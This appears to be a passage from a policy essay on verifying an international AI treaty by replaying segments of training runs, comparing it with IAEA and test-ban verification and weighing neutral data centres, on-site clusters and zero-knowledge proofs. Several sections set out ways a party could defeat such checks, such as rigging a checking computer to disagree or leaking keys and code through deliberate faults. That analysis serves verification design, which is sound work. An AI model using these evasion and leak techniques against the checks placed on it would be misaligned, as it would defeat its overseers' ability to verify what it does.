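A facility that needs exact results could stock the types of accelerator that each party uses for training, and it might not need many of each. In Gensyn's audit, a single device does the work of every accelerator in the cluster in turn and adds up the contributions in the original order. So the facility would have to match the type of chip but not the size of the cluster, as long as it knew the order of the additions. It would also have to keep old chips working if the verifying party could demand a replay years later. Export controls might prevent it from buying some chips, and each side may distrust chips made by the other.

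Emulation avoids most of these problems because each side can run the emulator on processors it trusts, but it is slow. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and trains on five million tokens per update. At about six operations per parameter per token, one update takes $3 \times 10^{18}$ operations. Cankaya's figures for a current server processor imply about $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ operations per second, and emulating the rounding probably makes the work at least ten times slower. One processor would need about three weeks for a single update.

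A thousand processors could emulate one update in about half an hour, but sixty segments of 100 updates each would take them more than four months. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would need about half a day for the same segments. Emulation therefore looks better suited to settling a dispute over a few updates than to routine checks.

Researchers also have to study each type of chip before an emulator can imitate it. They have described the arithmetic of NVIDIA's matrix units in detail, and AMD's to some extent. Neither Cankaya's emulator nor *Hawkeye* covers a Chinese accelerator, which would be a serious gap for a treaty between the United States and China. A state could fill it by handing over a few chips for testing, although the tests might reveal details of their design.

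The best arrangement is probably a mixture of these methods. Future declared runs could use deterministic code and log the details Cankaya describes, and the facility could replay them on matching chips and keep an emulator for disputes. The facility would still need a tolerance for runs that began before the rules took effect and for chips it could neither obtain nor emulate. The developer's choices during training largely determine which of these methods is possible. The IAEA can improve its instruments after a sample arrives, but a replay facility could not recover an order of additions that nobody recorded, so the parties would have to agree on those choices before the run begins.

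### Test runs with planted errors

A replay facility would need its own reference materials. OPEN-1B could be an early one, because Gensyn has released the model's training data, code, hashes and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. A cluster that replayed a step and got a different hash would have a fault. Unlike certified uranium, the record never runs out, and every country could have an identical copy. But a cluster could pass this test and still fail on a much larger model that uses different code, so the parties would need larger reference runs for each type of accelerator.

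They would also need records that are wrong in a known way. A tester could take an honest segment and skip an update, change a setting or add a few forbidden documents. Planting errors of different sizes would show how small a discrepancy the facility can detect and give an estimate of $q$, the probability that a check detects a false item. If a cluster caught 59 planted errors in a row, the parties could be about 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of errors of that kind. The tester would have to mix in honest segments, since otherwise a cluster that rejected every segment would get a perfect score.

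Keeping these tests blind would be harder than with uranium. Software can recognise a public reference run by its hash and work correctly only for that run. A convincing test has to resemble the inspected party's real records, which the verifying party has never seen. The isolated system might solve this by altering a few real segments at random after the inspected party has entered them. Both sides would have reviewed the program beforehand, but neither could predict which segments it would alter.

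Cankaya's working paper suggests another kind of blindness, in which the accelerator doing the replay would receive the inputs but not the result that the inspected party claims. A simpler device would then compare the claimed result with the replayed one, so a compromised accelerator could not copy the expected answer. Cankaya also recommends at least three small clusters with different hardware and software, one trusted by each party and one by a third party. They would release a verdict only if they all agreed. Like the two laboratories with the same faulty balance, the clusters could still agree on a wrong result if they shared a flaw, so they should have as little code in common as possible.

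Planted errors test a facility only against tricks that the testers have thought of. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists among the unsolved problems how to detect code and data designed to fool a partial replay. It recommends hiring teams to attack the proposed systems before states depend on them, and these teams could supply many of the test runs.

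## Who decides what a result means

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, and a developer has declared one of $5 \times 10^{23}$. The facility replays a segment and gets weights that differ from the recorded ones by more than the tolerance. That difference is a measurement. After checking their own machines, engineers might conclude that the recorded data and settings could not have produced the recorded weights, which is a technical finding. This wouldn't show that the developer did more training than it declared. Concluding that it did would be a judgement of violation, which would depend on evidence from outside the segment, such as the developer's explanation for the mismatch and its computing capacity.

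The argument from analogy depends on someone having the authority to take each of these steps. The IAEA and the CTBTO both separate the people who measure from the people who judge the results, but they divide the two roles at different points.

### How the IAEA finds a state in non-compliance

A partner laboratory only measures what is on a coded cloth, and the IAEA's secretariat interprets the measurements alongside whatever else it knows about the state. Under Article XII.C of the agency's Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors, a body of member states. If the Board finds that a state has not complied, it calls on the state to correct the non-compliance and reports the finding to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

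The safeguards agreement also lets the Board find that the agency cannot verify that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. This takes much less evidence, because the Board does not have to show that any material is missing. In 1993 it made both findings about North Korea.

North Korea's safeguards agreement entered into force in April 1992, nearly five years late (Fischer (1997), *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*). The country showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it had separated all of it from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste from the separation. If both came from the same operation, their isotopes should have matched. They didn't, which suggested that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste the inspectors had not seen. Hans Blix, then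 Director General, compared the plutonium and the waste to two gloves that don't match (IAEA (1993)). The analyses also suggested that the separation had taken place in several operations instead of one. They could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms, and a warhead takes several kilograms.

Blix told the Security Council that errors in such declarations are common and that closer investigation usually clears them up. For about six months after the discrepancies emerged in July 1992, the agency treated them as a possible error of this kind. It took more samples, asked for operating records and held talks in Vienna and North Korea. It also asked to sample two sites that appeared in satellite pictures to hold nuclear waste. Separating a kilogram of plutonium produces about 200 cubic metres of waste, which is much harder to hide than the plutonium. North Korea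 said the sites were military and refused. In February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection, the agency's first such request for an undeclared site. The Board supported him, and North Korea announced that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

On 1 April 1993, about nine months after the first discrepancies, the Board found North Korea in non-compliance. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea had denied access to information and places that the Board considered essential. That was enough to break the agreement, so the Board did not have to decide how much plutonium was missing or what it was for.

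North Korea later called the discrepancies a "deliberate fabrication" in a memorandum attached to Pak (1995), *Letter dated 21 March 1995 from the Permanent Representative*. In its technical argument, it did not dispute the isotope measurements. It said that the IAEA had calculated the expected plutonium from the average burnup of the fuel instead of the burnup of the damaged rods, and that the waste looked odd because scientists had poured solution from a 1975 experiment into the tank. Blix confirmed that on his May 1992 visit he had heard about a small experiment in 1975–77, though his account does not mention the tank. More accurate instruments would not have settled the technical dispute, which was about how to interpret the measurements, but samples from the two sites could have helped to test North Korea's explanations.

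The Board's decision also did little to change North Korea's behaviour. The Security Council voted 13 to 0, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to "invite" the country to meet its obligations. In May 1994 North Korea unloaded the reactor's fuel so haphazardly that reconstructing its history became virtually impossible, according to Fischer. About ten years after the original declaration, the IAEA still could not verify it.

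### Uranium at a bombed building in Syria

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in Syria. The IAEA told its Board in June 2008 about allegations that the building had been a nuclear reactor, and inspectors visited later that month. Syria let them take swipe samples but did not let them see the documents they had asked for, or debris and equipment from the building, according to the IAEA (2010). The swipes contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium of a type not in Syria's declared inventory.

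The IAEA and Syria described the same samples differently. The IAEA (2009) reported a "significant number" of particles, while Syria, in a letter in the IAEA (2008) report, called the number "very limited". Syria attributed the uranium to the Israeli missiles. When the IAEA asked Israel about this, Israel replied only that it rejected the claim and "could not have been the source" (IAEA).

In May 2011 the secretariat concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The particles alone could not have supported that conclusion, because natural uranium has other uses and does not reveal a building's design. The agency had also noted large quantities of graphite and barite that could have been used to build a reactor. Yukiya Amano, then Director General, called the conclusion the agency's "best assessment" of all the information it had, according to Nuclear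 Engineering International. In June, three years after the inspectors took their samples, the Board found Syria in breach for failing to declare the reactor and provide its design.

The investigation continued after the Board's decision. In 2024 Syria let the agency sample three locations that might have been connected with the building, and samples from one of them contained a significant number of natural uranium particles, SpaceWar reported in September 2025. The New Arab says the agency is still looking for a definitive conclusion, 17 years after the first swipes. Explaining the uranium has taken far longer than measuring it, as happened with the particles at Natanz in Iran.

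### What the test-ban treaty leaves to governments

The International Data Centre goes less far in interpreting results than the IAEA's secretariat. Under the protocol in the CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2022), it screens every event it locates and picks out those that look like earthquakes or other non-nuclear events. It gives each one a number showing how well it meets the screening criteria. It does this "without prejudice to final judgements with regard to the nature of any event", which remain the responsibility of the member states. A state can ask the Data Centre to apply the state's own criteria, or to help identify the source of a particular event. The Data Centre then does the work, but the result formally belongs to the state that asked for it.

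The treaty also provides for a collective judgement, but only once it is in force. A state could then require another state to explain itself within 48 hours, or request an on-site inspection. An Executive Council of 51 states would have to decide on the request within 96 hours, and approval would need at least 30 votes. Inspectors from neither the accusing nor the accused state would arrive within six days of the request and report the facts, including any observations on which they differed. The Council would then consider whether a violation had occurred and whether the accuser had abused its right to request an inspection. If the Council rejected a request as frivolous or abusive, it could make the accuser pay for the preparations or suspend the accuser's right to make requests.

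The system has worked well when nobody disputed what had happened. According to the CTBTO (2026), the monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, including the one in September 2017. North Korea had announced the explosions itself, so governments did not need the Data Centre to establish that they were nuclear.

### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under-secretary of state, accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls it the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the test-ban treaty. China called the claim groundless and said the United States wanted a pretext to resume its own tests, which President Trump had announced the previous October.

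Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, responded the same day. He said the monitoring system had detected no event consistent with a nuclear weapon test at that time and that more detailed analysis had not changed this. Eleven days later another American official, Christopher Yeaw, gave the time and magnitude of the alleged explosion. He cited a seismic station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from China's Lop Nur test site, and said there was "very little possibility" that the event was anything but an explosion (The Annapurna Express' *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*). The station, PS23, belongs to the CTBTO's own network (Al Arabiya English's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*, 2026).

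Floyd then issued a second statement (CTBTO (2026)). The network had in fact detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. It can currently identify events consistent with nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and the two events were far below that. He said nobody could confidently assess their cause from this data alone.

His two statements are consistent, but a reader of the first might easily have thought that the CTBTO had cleared China, which its data couldn't do because the events were too small. The United States also alleged that China had muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Liang cites a 2012 report by the National Academies of Sciences, which found that a cavity in rock could reduce the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of 20 to 40. An explosion of 300 tonnes would then look like one of 7.5 to 15 tonnes. The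 technique is difficult, and this calculation doesn't show that China used it, but it means that a weak signal fits the accusation as well as it fits a small earthquake.

Norway's NORSAR independently examined the event and found compression waves that were strong relative to the shear waves, which can indicate an explosion. But natural earthquakes can also produce this pattern, especially in data from only one good station. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

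An on-site inspection might have provided better evidence if the treaty had been in force and someone had asked for one in 2020. Even then, one inspection could not have covered both of the locations that Floyd gave, because they are about 59 kilometres apart and the treaty does not let an inspection area extend more than 50 kilometres in any direction.

### When a replay fails

Cankaya's inference example includes three ways a check can fail, and the same failures could occur when a facility replays a segment of training.

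- **The record is missing or does not match its hash.** This counts as an outright failure, but a broken disk or an accidental deletion can cause it as well as an attempt to hide something.
- **The re-run does not reproduce the recorded result.** The inspected party may have misdescribed the computation, or logged the wrong software version, or the equipment may have a fault.
- **The checking computers disagree.** No result then leaves the isolated system. One of the computers may be faulty, or its owner may have rigged it.

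None of these failures shows intent, since each could also happen innocently, and the facility could not tell the difference. Disagreement between the computers is especially hard to interpret because either side could cause it to block a result. An inspected party that expected to fail could rig its own computer to disagree, replacing an incriminating result with an ambiguous one. In Cankaya's design, the disagreement would still trigger an investigation.

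Cankaya does not specify what an investigation would involve, calling this partly a political question, but says the parties should agree beforehand on a procedure that reveals more at each stage and reliably determines whether the failure was due to error or malice. Cankaya cites the American assessment of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war as an example of what can happen when governments act on ambiguous technical evidence.

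The nuclear cases suggest that this standard is too high. The IAEA never found out how much plutonium North Korea had separated before 1992, and it was still investigating Syria in 2025. A replay treaty would need a rule for failures whose cause remains unknown. It could follow the North Korean precedent and make it a violation to refuse the next stage of an investigation. A failed segment would then not be a violation in itself, but the inspected party could not decline to explain it.

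The investigation could begin with the steps that reveal least. The facility would replay the segment on another machine, which would expose most random hardware faults. If the mismatch remained, the inspected party could correct its log, for instance by naming a different software version, and the facility would try again. The treaty should limit the number of corrections, or a cheater could keep adjusting the log until the replay matched. If the mismatch still remained, the facility could search for the update at which the weights first diverged, and a human assessor could read the relevant code.

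Each stage would need a deadline. North Korea's case took nine months to reach a finding, and a large training run could be over by then. The test-ban treaty's limits of 48 and 96 hours are a better model for the early stages, though investigating complicated code would take longer. The treaty's penalties for abusive requests would also be useful, because a verifying party might demand one investigation after another to see a rival's code. The treaty's rule against inspectors from the accusing and accused states would be harder to copy if those two states employed most of the people who understood the code.

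### A limit on false alarms

The parties would also have to agree on how many failures are normal. At the earlier figures of one honest failure in a thousand checks and 3,000 checks per audit, an honest developer would average three failures per audit. If the facility reported developers to governments only after eight or more failures in an audit, it would wrongly report an honest developer in about 1.2% of audits. With monthly audits, an honest developer would have about a 13% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

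A higher limit would reduce this risk but let more cheaters pass. A developer who had falsified 0.1% of the segments would expect about six failures, three honest and three from falsified segments, and would have only about a one-in-four chance of reaching the limit of eight. A developer who had falsified 1% would expect about 33 failures and almost certainly exceed the limit.

Replaying failed segments again separates these cases much better than counting them. A random hardware fault will rarely recur on another machine, whereas a false record should fail again. The facility could automatically replay every failed segment and count only those that failed twice. A software bug could still make an honestly recorded segment fail repeatedly, so the facility would still need some limit.

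Cankaya gives another reason for a limit. The verifying party's computer could be rigged to produce faults, each of which could leak one bit of secret information. The parties would therefore agree on a fault rate above which they would suspect the computer itself.

### Who would judge under a draft AI treaty

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Cankaya also works, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and verification, and the two states would also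 verify compliance independently.

A replay facility would be closer to the test-ban treaty than to the IAEA, because each of the two main parties would have to satisfy itself that the other was complying. But a council of two would struggle to settle a disputed replay. If finding a violation took both votes, the accused could block it, and if it took only one, the finding would be little more than an accusation. The IAEA's Board, by contrast, could find against North Korea without its consent, and the test-ban treaty lets the accuser and the accused join the debate on an inspection but not vote on it.

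Other states could break a tie if they joined the council. Scher and colleagues allow for this, but they also want to limit how many states must agree to rule changes, so that the treaty can adapt quickly. It could still do so if the two powers set the rules and a larger group judged disputed cases. But either power seems unlikely to accept a verdict from states with little AI industry of their own, at least for a failure that might halt an important training run.

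### A central verdict or shared data

A verdict from a central institution gives governments something definite to act on, but it also makes that institution a target. In March 1993 North Korea accused IAEA officials of joining a hostile country's plot and refused to receive inspectors. The agency had relied partly on American satellite pictures, which made the accusation easier to make. A replay facility would face similar pressure, notably from its largest contributors.

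The CTBTO avoids some of this pressure by sharing its data. In 2026 any signatory could study the recordings for itself, so the CTBTO did not have to side with the United States or China. But even with access to the same data, the United States remained confident that China had tested a weapon, and China denied it. The CTBTO could only explain why its data did not settle the matter.

Training records are too secret to share in this way. The facility could share the hashes, the results of its checks and the rate at which honest segments fail, but other states could not repeat a replay from these, so no equivalent of NORSAR could offer a second opinion. Governments would therefore depend more on the facility's technical findings than they do on the Data Centre's, even if the treaty left the final judgement to governments. If a developer had published the whole training record, however, any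 state with enough computing power could replay the run.

The treaty could reduce the pressure on the facility by restricting it to a few findings with agreed wording. The facility might report that a record reproduced the declared result, that it failed to do so on machines that had passed their tests, or that the check was inconclusive. The wording for an inconclusive check would need particular care, so that governments could not present it as proof of innocence or guilt.

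## What the records reveal, and where the replay could be done

A replay facility has to take in the whole training record, even if it reports only an agreed phrase. The nuclear comparison is weakest here. Analysts can infer what happened inside a plant from the isotopes in a swipe sample, or under a mountain from seismic data on how the ground moved, but they learn little else. Isotopes can show that someone enriched uranium to 36%, for example, but not how to build the centrifuge. A training record contains the model, the data and the methods themselves, and no ordinary computer can replay a segment without them.

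Harack and colleagues count this directness as a strength, because a test that runs on the actual data can check detailed rules, while a proxy such as power use can only support broad guesses. But it also makes the record worth stealing. Scher and Thiergart think that if states ever need this kind of verification, a model's weights and code may be among the most sensitive information a government has, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons.

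The parts of a record also differ in how easily they leak. The weights of a large model can take up a terabyte or more, so a thief needs physical access or a fast connection. A new training method might fit on a page, and an engineer could remember it.

### What the IAEA keeps confidential

The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement requires the agency to protect commercial and industrial secrets and any other confidential information it learns through inspections. The agency may not share this information with other states or the public. Only the Board of Governors and staff who need particular facts for their safeguards work may receive them. The additional protocol allows "managed access", in which a state arranges a visit so that inspectors do not see commercially valuable details or details that would help someone build a weapon.

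Most of these rules restrict people who have already learned a secret. That is tolerable when the secret is how much uranium a plant handles, but punishing someone who leaked a working model would not get the model back.

Identifying samples only by code, as the IAEA does, would not help much either. The IAEA's codes hide where a swipe was taken, which is often the most sensitive thing about it, because particles of enriched uranium are not evidence against any country until someone knows where they were found. The contents of a training record are valuable no matter who made it, so a thief who copied a model could start using it the same day, even if it were unlabelled.

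A less prominent clause of the safeguards agreement is a better precedent. If a state regards a facility's design information as particularly sensitive, it can ask the IAEA to examine the documents on the state's own premises instead of handing them over, provided they stay available there for further examination. States and the agency have therefore already accepted that some secret information can be inspected without leaving the state's premises. Training records would be harder to examine this way than drawings, because inspectors would need a powerful computer that both sides trust, and someone would have to supply it.

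### Warheads behind an information barrier

Arms control researchers have worked on a more closely related problem. A treaty might require a state to show that an object is a real warhead before dismantling it, but a detailed measurement of the warhead's radiation could reveal its design. An information barrier is equipment that sits between the detector and the inspector, analyses the measurement and shows only whether it matches a real warhead.

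Cankaya cites two such systems. CIVET analyses the detector's data with jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and gives the inspectors only a "go" or "no-go". TRIS does a similar job with custom hardware built for one operation on a compressed radiation spectrum.

A replay that outputs only "passed" or "failed" is an information barrier for training records. CIVET and TRIS examine a small set of measurements and answer one fixed question, so their electronics can be very simple, but a replay needs accelerators with billions of transistors, running complicated software. Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" even in electronic systems generally. No arms control treaty has yet relied on an information barrier to authenticate warheads, so even the simpler barriers have no record of use between rivals.

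Barriers also make a bad result hard to follow up, because an inspector who gets a "no-go" cannot look at the spectrum to find out why. A replay facility would have the same problem after a failed segment, unless the inspected party agreed to reveal more.

### Huawei's source code in Britain

In 2010 the Chinese company Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, in southern England, where security-cleared British experts studied the source code of equipment it was selling to British telephone networks. Huawei owned and funded the centre, and from 2014 a board chaired by a senior British cyber security official oversaw its work. Harack and colleagues cite the centre as a precedent for letting people examine sensitive code in a controlled place.

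The centre's main difficulty was confirming that the source code its staff read was the code running in the networks. Its oversight board warned that they could not be sure of this. They would have needed to compile the source code themselves and get exactly the program installed in the equipment, and Huawei's way of building software made this very hard. A replay facility would face the same two problems if it could not reproduce a run exactly, or could not tie the record to the machines that supposedly produced it.

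Huawei also had a commercial reason to cooperate, because it wanted to sell in Britain. Only Huawei was inspected, and it could have left the market if the terms became too intrusive. Two rival states checking each other's most advanced models would have more to lose and no such commercial incentive. Although the centre is good evidence that a firm will show its code to foreigners under controlled conditions, it is weak evidence that a government would show them its best model.

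### A data centre in a neutral country

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre. A third state or an international institution would control it, and both parties would verify and monitor it. In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave unless both parties agreed.

In its most secure form, the centre would have an air gap, meaning no connection to the outside. Once the verifying party has chosen a segment, the inspected party encrypts the record, and couriers take the disks to the centre while the decryption keys travel separately, so a thief would need both to read the record. The inspected party can also encrypt each key so that only the machine doing the replay can unlock it.

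Inside the facility, the replay would use confidential computing to hide the data from whoever operates the machines. A key built into the chip would sign a statement of which code is running, and both sides would have inspected that code beforehand. Each side would learn the result without seeing the other's files.

Under this arrangement, neither party gets the special access that would come with hosting the replay in its own territory. The inspected party keeps its own hardware and data for everyday use, so no central body gains control of its AI industry. Using several such centres and giving each side the right to wipe the machines would also limit the host's power.

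Harack and colleagues claim further advantages for a much larger neutral centre where states would also train and run their models. The records would never need to leave the site, because the replay could run on machines beside the ones used for training. The verifying party would probably trust the site more than one run by the inspected party, and there would be fewer data centres to monitor. Sharing a centre would also discourage states from leaving the agreement. A centre built only for verification would lack these advantages, so they are not reasons to expect a small replay facility to work.

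They think construction could start immediately, but admit that the main technical barriers are security problems with no publicly known robust solution. They cite a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that few if any institutions could withstand sustained attacks by the most capable states.

Joint monitoring makes it harder to keep data confidential, because a sensor meant to detect tampering can also leak information. For example, measuring an accelerator's power use a thousand times a second can reveal data even when confidential computing hides its memory. Averages over longer periods are much safer. If an air gap also cuts the monitoring equipment off from the outside, it is unclear how either side could check remotely that the other had not tampered with that equipment.

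Confidential computing may also fail against someone with physical access to the machine. Scher and Thiergart noted in 2024 that NVIDIA had not designed its version to resist advanced physical attacks. The facility would therefore still need guards and locked doors to protect the chips.

Harack and colleagues take no position on whether an international institution should run this work. Baker and colleagues note that an inspected party may trust a third party's good faith more readily than a rival's. But a third-party body might take longer to set up, and it would lack a major power's intelligence services. As a compromise, they suggest that a national verification office hire citizens of third countries for some of the work.

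### A few racks inside the inspected data centre

Cankaya starts from a stricter rule, that confidential data should never leave the monitored facility, even when encrypted. The verifying party would instead bring its computers to the facility. An on-site evaluation environment would house at least three small clusters, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, and might fit in as few as three server racks.

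To start a check, the verifying party would send in the hashes of the items it had chosen, through an optical fibre that carries signals only inwards. The device at the outer end has a laser but no receiver, and the one at the inner end has a receiver but no laser. The inspected party would watch for any light travelling outwards. It would then enter the matching records, and glass splitters would copy them to all three clusters.

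Each cluster checks the records against the hashes and repeats the computation. If the clusters' outputs agree, the result goes out through retransmitting equipment, of the kind Cankaya proposes for network taps, that removes messages hidden in the signal. By default the result would be very short, perhaps only the hashes of the items the clusters checked.

The main advantage of this design is that no party has to trust a rival's chips. The verifying party relies on its own cluster to report a mismatch, and the inspected party relies on the comparison to stop that cluster from sending out anything else. To fake a pass, the inspected party would have to take over the other two clusters at once and make both produce the false answer it needs. It could practise on copies in secret, but one failed attempt on the real clusters might expose it.

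The design also suits replay better than it suits some other kinds of checking. Harack and colleagues point out that the verifying party has secrets too, such as unpublished tests for dangerous abilities, and would not want to run those tests in a rival's building. A replay mostly repeats what the record already describes, so the verifying party has little left to hide once it has named the segments to be replayed.

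The rival's programmable machines would handle the inspected party's weights and code. Cankaya would accept a small leak from the data centre's ordinary servers, because a slow enough channel makes secret work on them impractical. But even a few bits leaked from the evaluation environment could matter. A hidden channel carrying 1,000 bits per second would take about 250 years to leak a model with a trillion one-byte weights, but 13 minutes to leak 100 kilobytes of source code and about a quarter of a second to leak a 256-bit encryption key.

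Deliberate faults, which Cankaya counts as leaking one bit each, could carry more if the verifying party can see which checks failed. In an audit of 3,000 checks, choosing where to place a single fault could convey up to

$$\log_2 3{,}000 \approx 11.6 \text{ bits}$$

and choosing where to place three could convey about 32. If honest equipment also averaged three failures per audit, such faults would not look unusual. The environment could narrow this channel by reporting only the total number of faults until a second replay had confirmed a particular failure.

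Cankaya leaves several practical questions open, including how to install the rival clusters, how to power them safely and which device should feed in the records before the signal splits. The most serious is the number of environments, since each monitored data centre would need its own and each one is another place from which secrets could leak to the verifying party. Fewer, shared environments would be easier to guard, but the records would then have to leave the data centres.

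### A proof instead of a place

A zero-knowledge proof could make a trusted place unnecessary. It lets the inspected party show that it knows some private information $w$ for which

$$C(x, w) = y$$

without revealing more about $w$ than $x$ and $y$ already imply. $C$ is a computation that both sides know, $x$ is its public input and $y$ its public output.

For a replay, $x$ could be the hashes of the saved state and the data at the start of a segment, and $w$ could be the files themselves. $C$ would check that the files match their hashes, carry out the updates and hash the resulting weights. If $y$ equals the hash that the inspected party committed to earlier, the segment passes. The inspected party computes the proof and the verifying party checks it, each on its own machines, so the records stay with the inspected party and neither side relies on the other's chips.

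Some kinds of proof can be checked by anyone who receives them. Governments could share these proofs much as they share seismic data, and an outside institute could use them to give a second opinion on a training run without seeing it, which neither a neutral centre nor an on-site environment allows.

The obstacle is the amount of computation a proof requires. Cankaya reports figures for inference but none for training. ZKML, an early system, needed about an hour on 128 processor cores, with a terabyte of memory, to prove one run of a model with 81 million parameters. zkLLM, a later system designed for language models, proved one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds on a single A100 accelerator. Running the pass without a proof would take that accelerator roughly half a second, so the proof took about 1,600 times as long.

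Sampling can make even this practical for inference. Cankaya imagines a fleet of 200,000 accelerators serving a model of that size. Setting aside 100 of them for proving would produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all the proofs succeeded, the verifying party could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests had broken the rules. A model 100 times larger would need about 1,000 accelerators for the same assurance, if the computation needed for a proof keeps growing with the square root of the model's size, as it did in zkLLM's tests.

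Training is much harder. Take the earlier example of a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and trains on five million tokens per update. Suppose that zkLLM's costs scale in the same way, and that the backward pass, which nobody has included in these figures, makes each proof three times as expensive. One update would then take

$$803 \times \sqrt{\frac{100}{13}} \times \frac{5{,}000{,}000}{2{,}048} \times 3 \approx 1.6 \times 10^7 \text{ seconds}$$

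on one accelerator, or about 190 days. Sixty segments of 100 updates each would occupy 1,000 accelerators for about three years, compared with half a day for an ordinary replay on newer chips.

The verifying party could reduce the computation needed by sampling single updates instead of whole segments. Proving sixty updates would take the same 1,000 accelerators about eleven days. The developer would have to commit to a hash after every update but would not need to save every state, because a deterministic run can recreate any state from the last one saved before it. Specialised hardware could also make proofs 10 to 100 times faster, according to a survey that Cankaya cites. Proving a few dozen updates of a large run might therefore become realistic, although this estimate depends heavily on the guess about the backward pass.

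Rounding is another difficulty. These proofs work with whole numbers, but accelerators mostly use floating-point numbers. A whole-number version of the calculation would produce slightly different weights, so their hash would not match the committed one. Either engineers would have to reproduce the accelerator's rounding inside the proof, which remains an open problem, or developers would have to train in integer arithmetic from the start.

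The usual proof systems also reveal the model's architecture, such as its number of layers, because the structure of the proof depends on it. Researchers have found a way to hide the architecture of convolutional networks, which are used mainly for images, so that the proof reveals only a network's approximate scale. A developer of large language models might not want to reveal even that much. If the inspected party fails to produce a valid proof, the verifying party doesn't learn why, so it would still need somewhere to investigate.

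### Trusted clusters and the mutually trusted data centre

Baker and colleagues use Shavit's term "trusted cluster" for an arrangement that divides the guarding between the two sides. The verifying party would supply, protect and operate the chips, so that it could trust their results. The inspected party would control the surrounding area, where it could block wired connections and radio signals, supervise the operators, stop people from carrying out storage devices and limit how much information left the cluster.

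This arrangement is closest to the neutral data centre, because the record goes to a separate secure site that both sides guard. But as in Cankaya's proposal, the verifying party relies on its own chips instead of shared ones. The inspected party takes the greater risk, because a rival would be operating the machine that holds its model. Baker and colleagues reply that guards in the inspected party's own data centres can be bribed too, so it already faces some of this risk. That is true, but the staff there do not usually work for the rival.

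The mutually trusted data centre that Scher and Thiergart describe is also the closest to the neutral facility. They say more about what it must achieve than about how to build it. Every party would have to believe that it revealed only whether the declaration was correct. They warn that this might require new AI hardware or very strict security, and that secrecy that works in principle could be hard to achieve in practice.

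### Where the proposals disagree

| | Neutral data centre | On-site environment | Zero-knowledge proof | Trusted cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Where the record goes** | To a third country, encrypted | Nowhere | Nowhere | To a separate secure cluster |
| **Whose chips do the checking** | Chips that both sides have verified | Each party's own | Each party's own | The verifying party's |
| **Places to guard against leaks to a rival** | One or a few | One in each monitored data centre | None beyond the developer's own | A small number |
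| **Main obstacle** | Security against capable states | Security at every site | Cost, especially for large training runs | A rival operates the machines |

The sharpest disagreement is over whether an encrypted record may leave the country. Harack and colleagues would allow it. One of their designs uses keys from both sides to encrypt everything that leaves the neutral centre, so even someone who copied the files could not read them without both sides' help.

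Cankaya's argument is stronger for the most valuable models. A rival with an encrypted copy needs only the key, and the leak calculation shows that a key can leak quickly through a channel far too slow for the weights. A stolen key is useless to the rival if the record has stayed at home. A rival could also keep the copy for years and wait for a better attack. Locking a key to a particular machine uses public-key encryption, and a large quantum computer could break the most common kinds. Newer kinds should resist this, and an old model may be worth little by then, so encryption might be good enough for less advanced runs.

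The parties would also have to settle whether rivals can trust the same chip. Cankaya recommends that researchers largely give up on establishing such trust for processors as complex as accelerators. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip by changing only how it distributes certain impurities in the silicon. This adds no circuits and leaves the layout unchanged, so it would be very hard to detect even with an electron microscope.

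Harack and colleagues are more hopeful. They suggest that engineers from rival states could develop the verification equipment together, as American and Soviet teams did for nuclear verification, or publish the designs and pay large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. These approaches could work well for software and simple devices, but they would not reveal sabotage during manufacture. The history of information barriers also gives little reason to expect success with anything as complicated as an AI accelerator.

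Baker and colleagues describe two intermediate options. The verifying party could run the inspected party's type of accelerator but surround it with processors and network chips from its own suppliers. It could also have the inspected party convert its code to run on the verifying party's hardware, and check whether the results roughly agree. Emulating the inspected party's accelerator would be safer, but an expert they interviewed estimated that it would cost around 10,000 times as much as running the real one, far more than Cankaya's figures suggest.

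This disagreement need not determine where the replay takes place. A neutral data centre could house three separately trusted clusters that compare their outputs, and it would then depend much less on confidential computing.

One of those reasons is how many sites they can guard. Suppose each site has a 1% chance per year of a serious leak, independently of the others. One neutral centre would then have a 1% chance, while the chance of at least one leak among 50 on-site environments would be

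$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$$

This makes the on-site design look worse than it is, because a leak at one data centre would expose only the records checked there, while a leak at the neutral centre might expose records from all 50. But that would be little comfort to a state whose best model was trained at the data centre that leaked.

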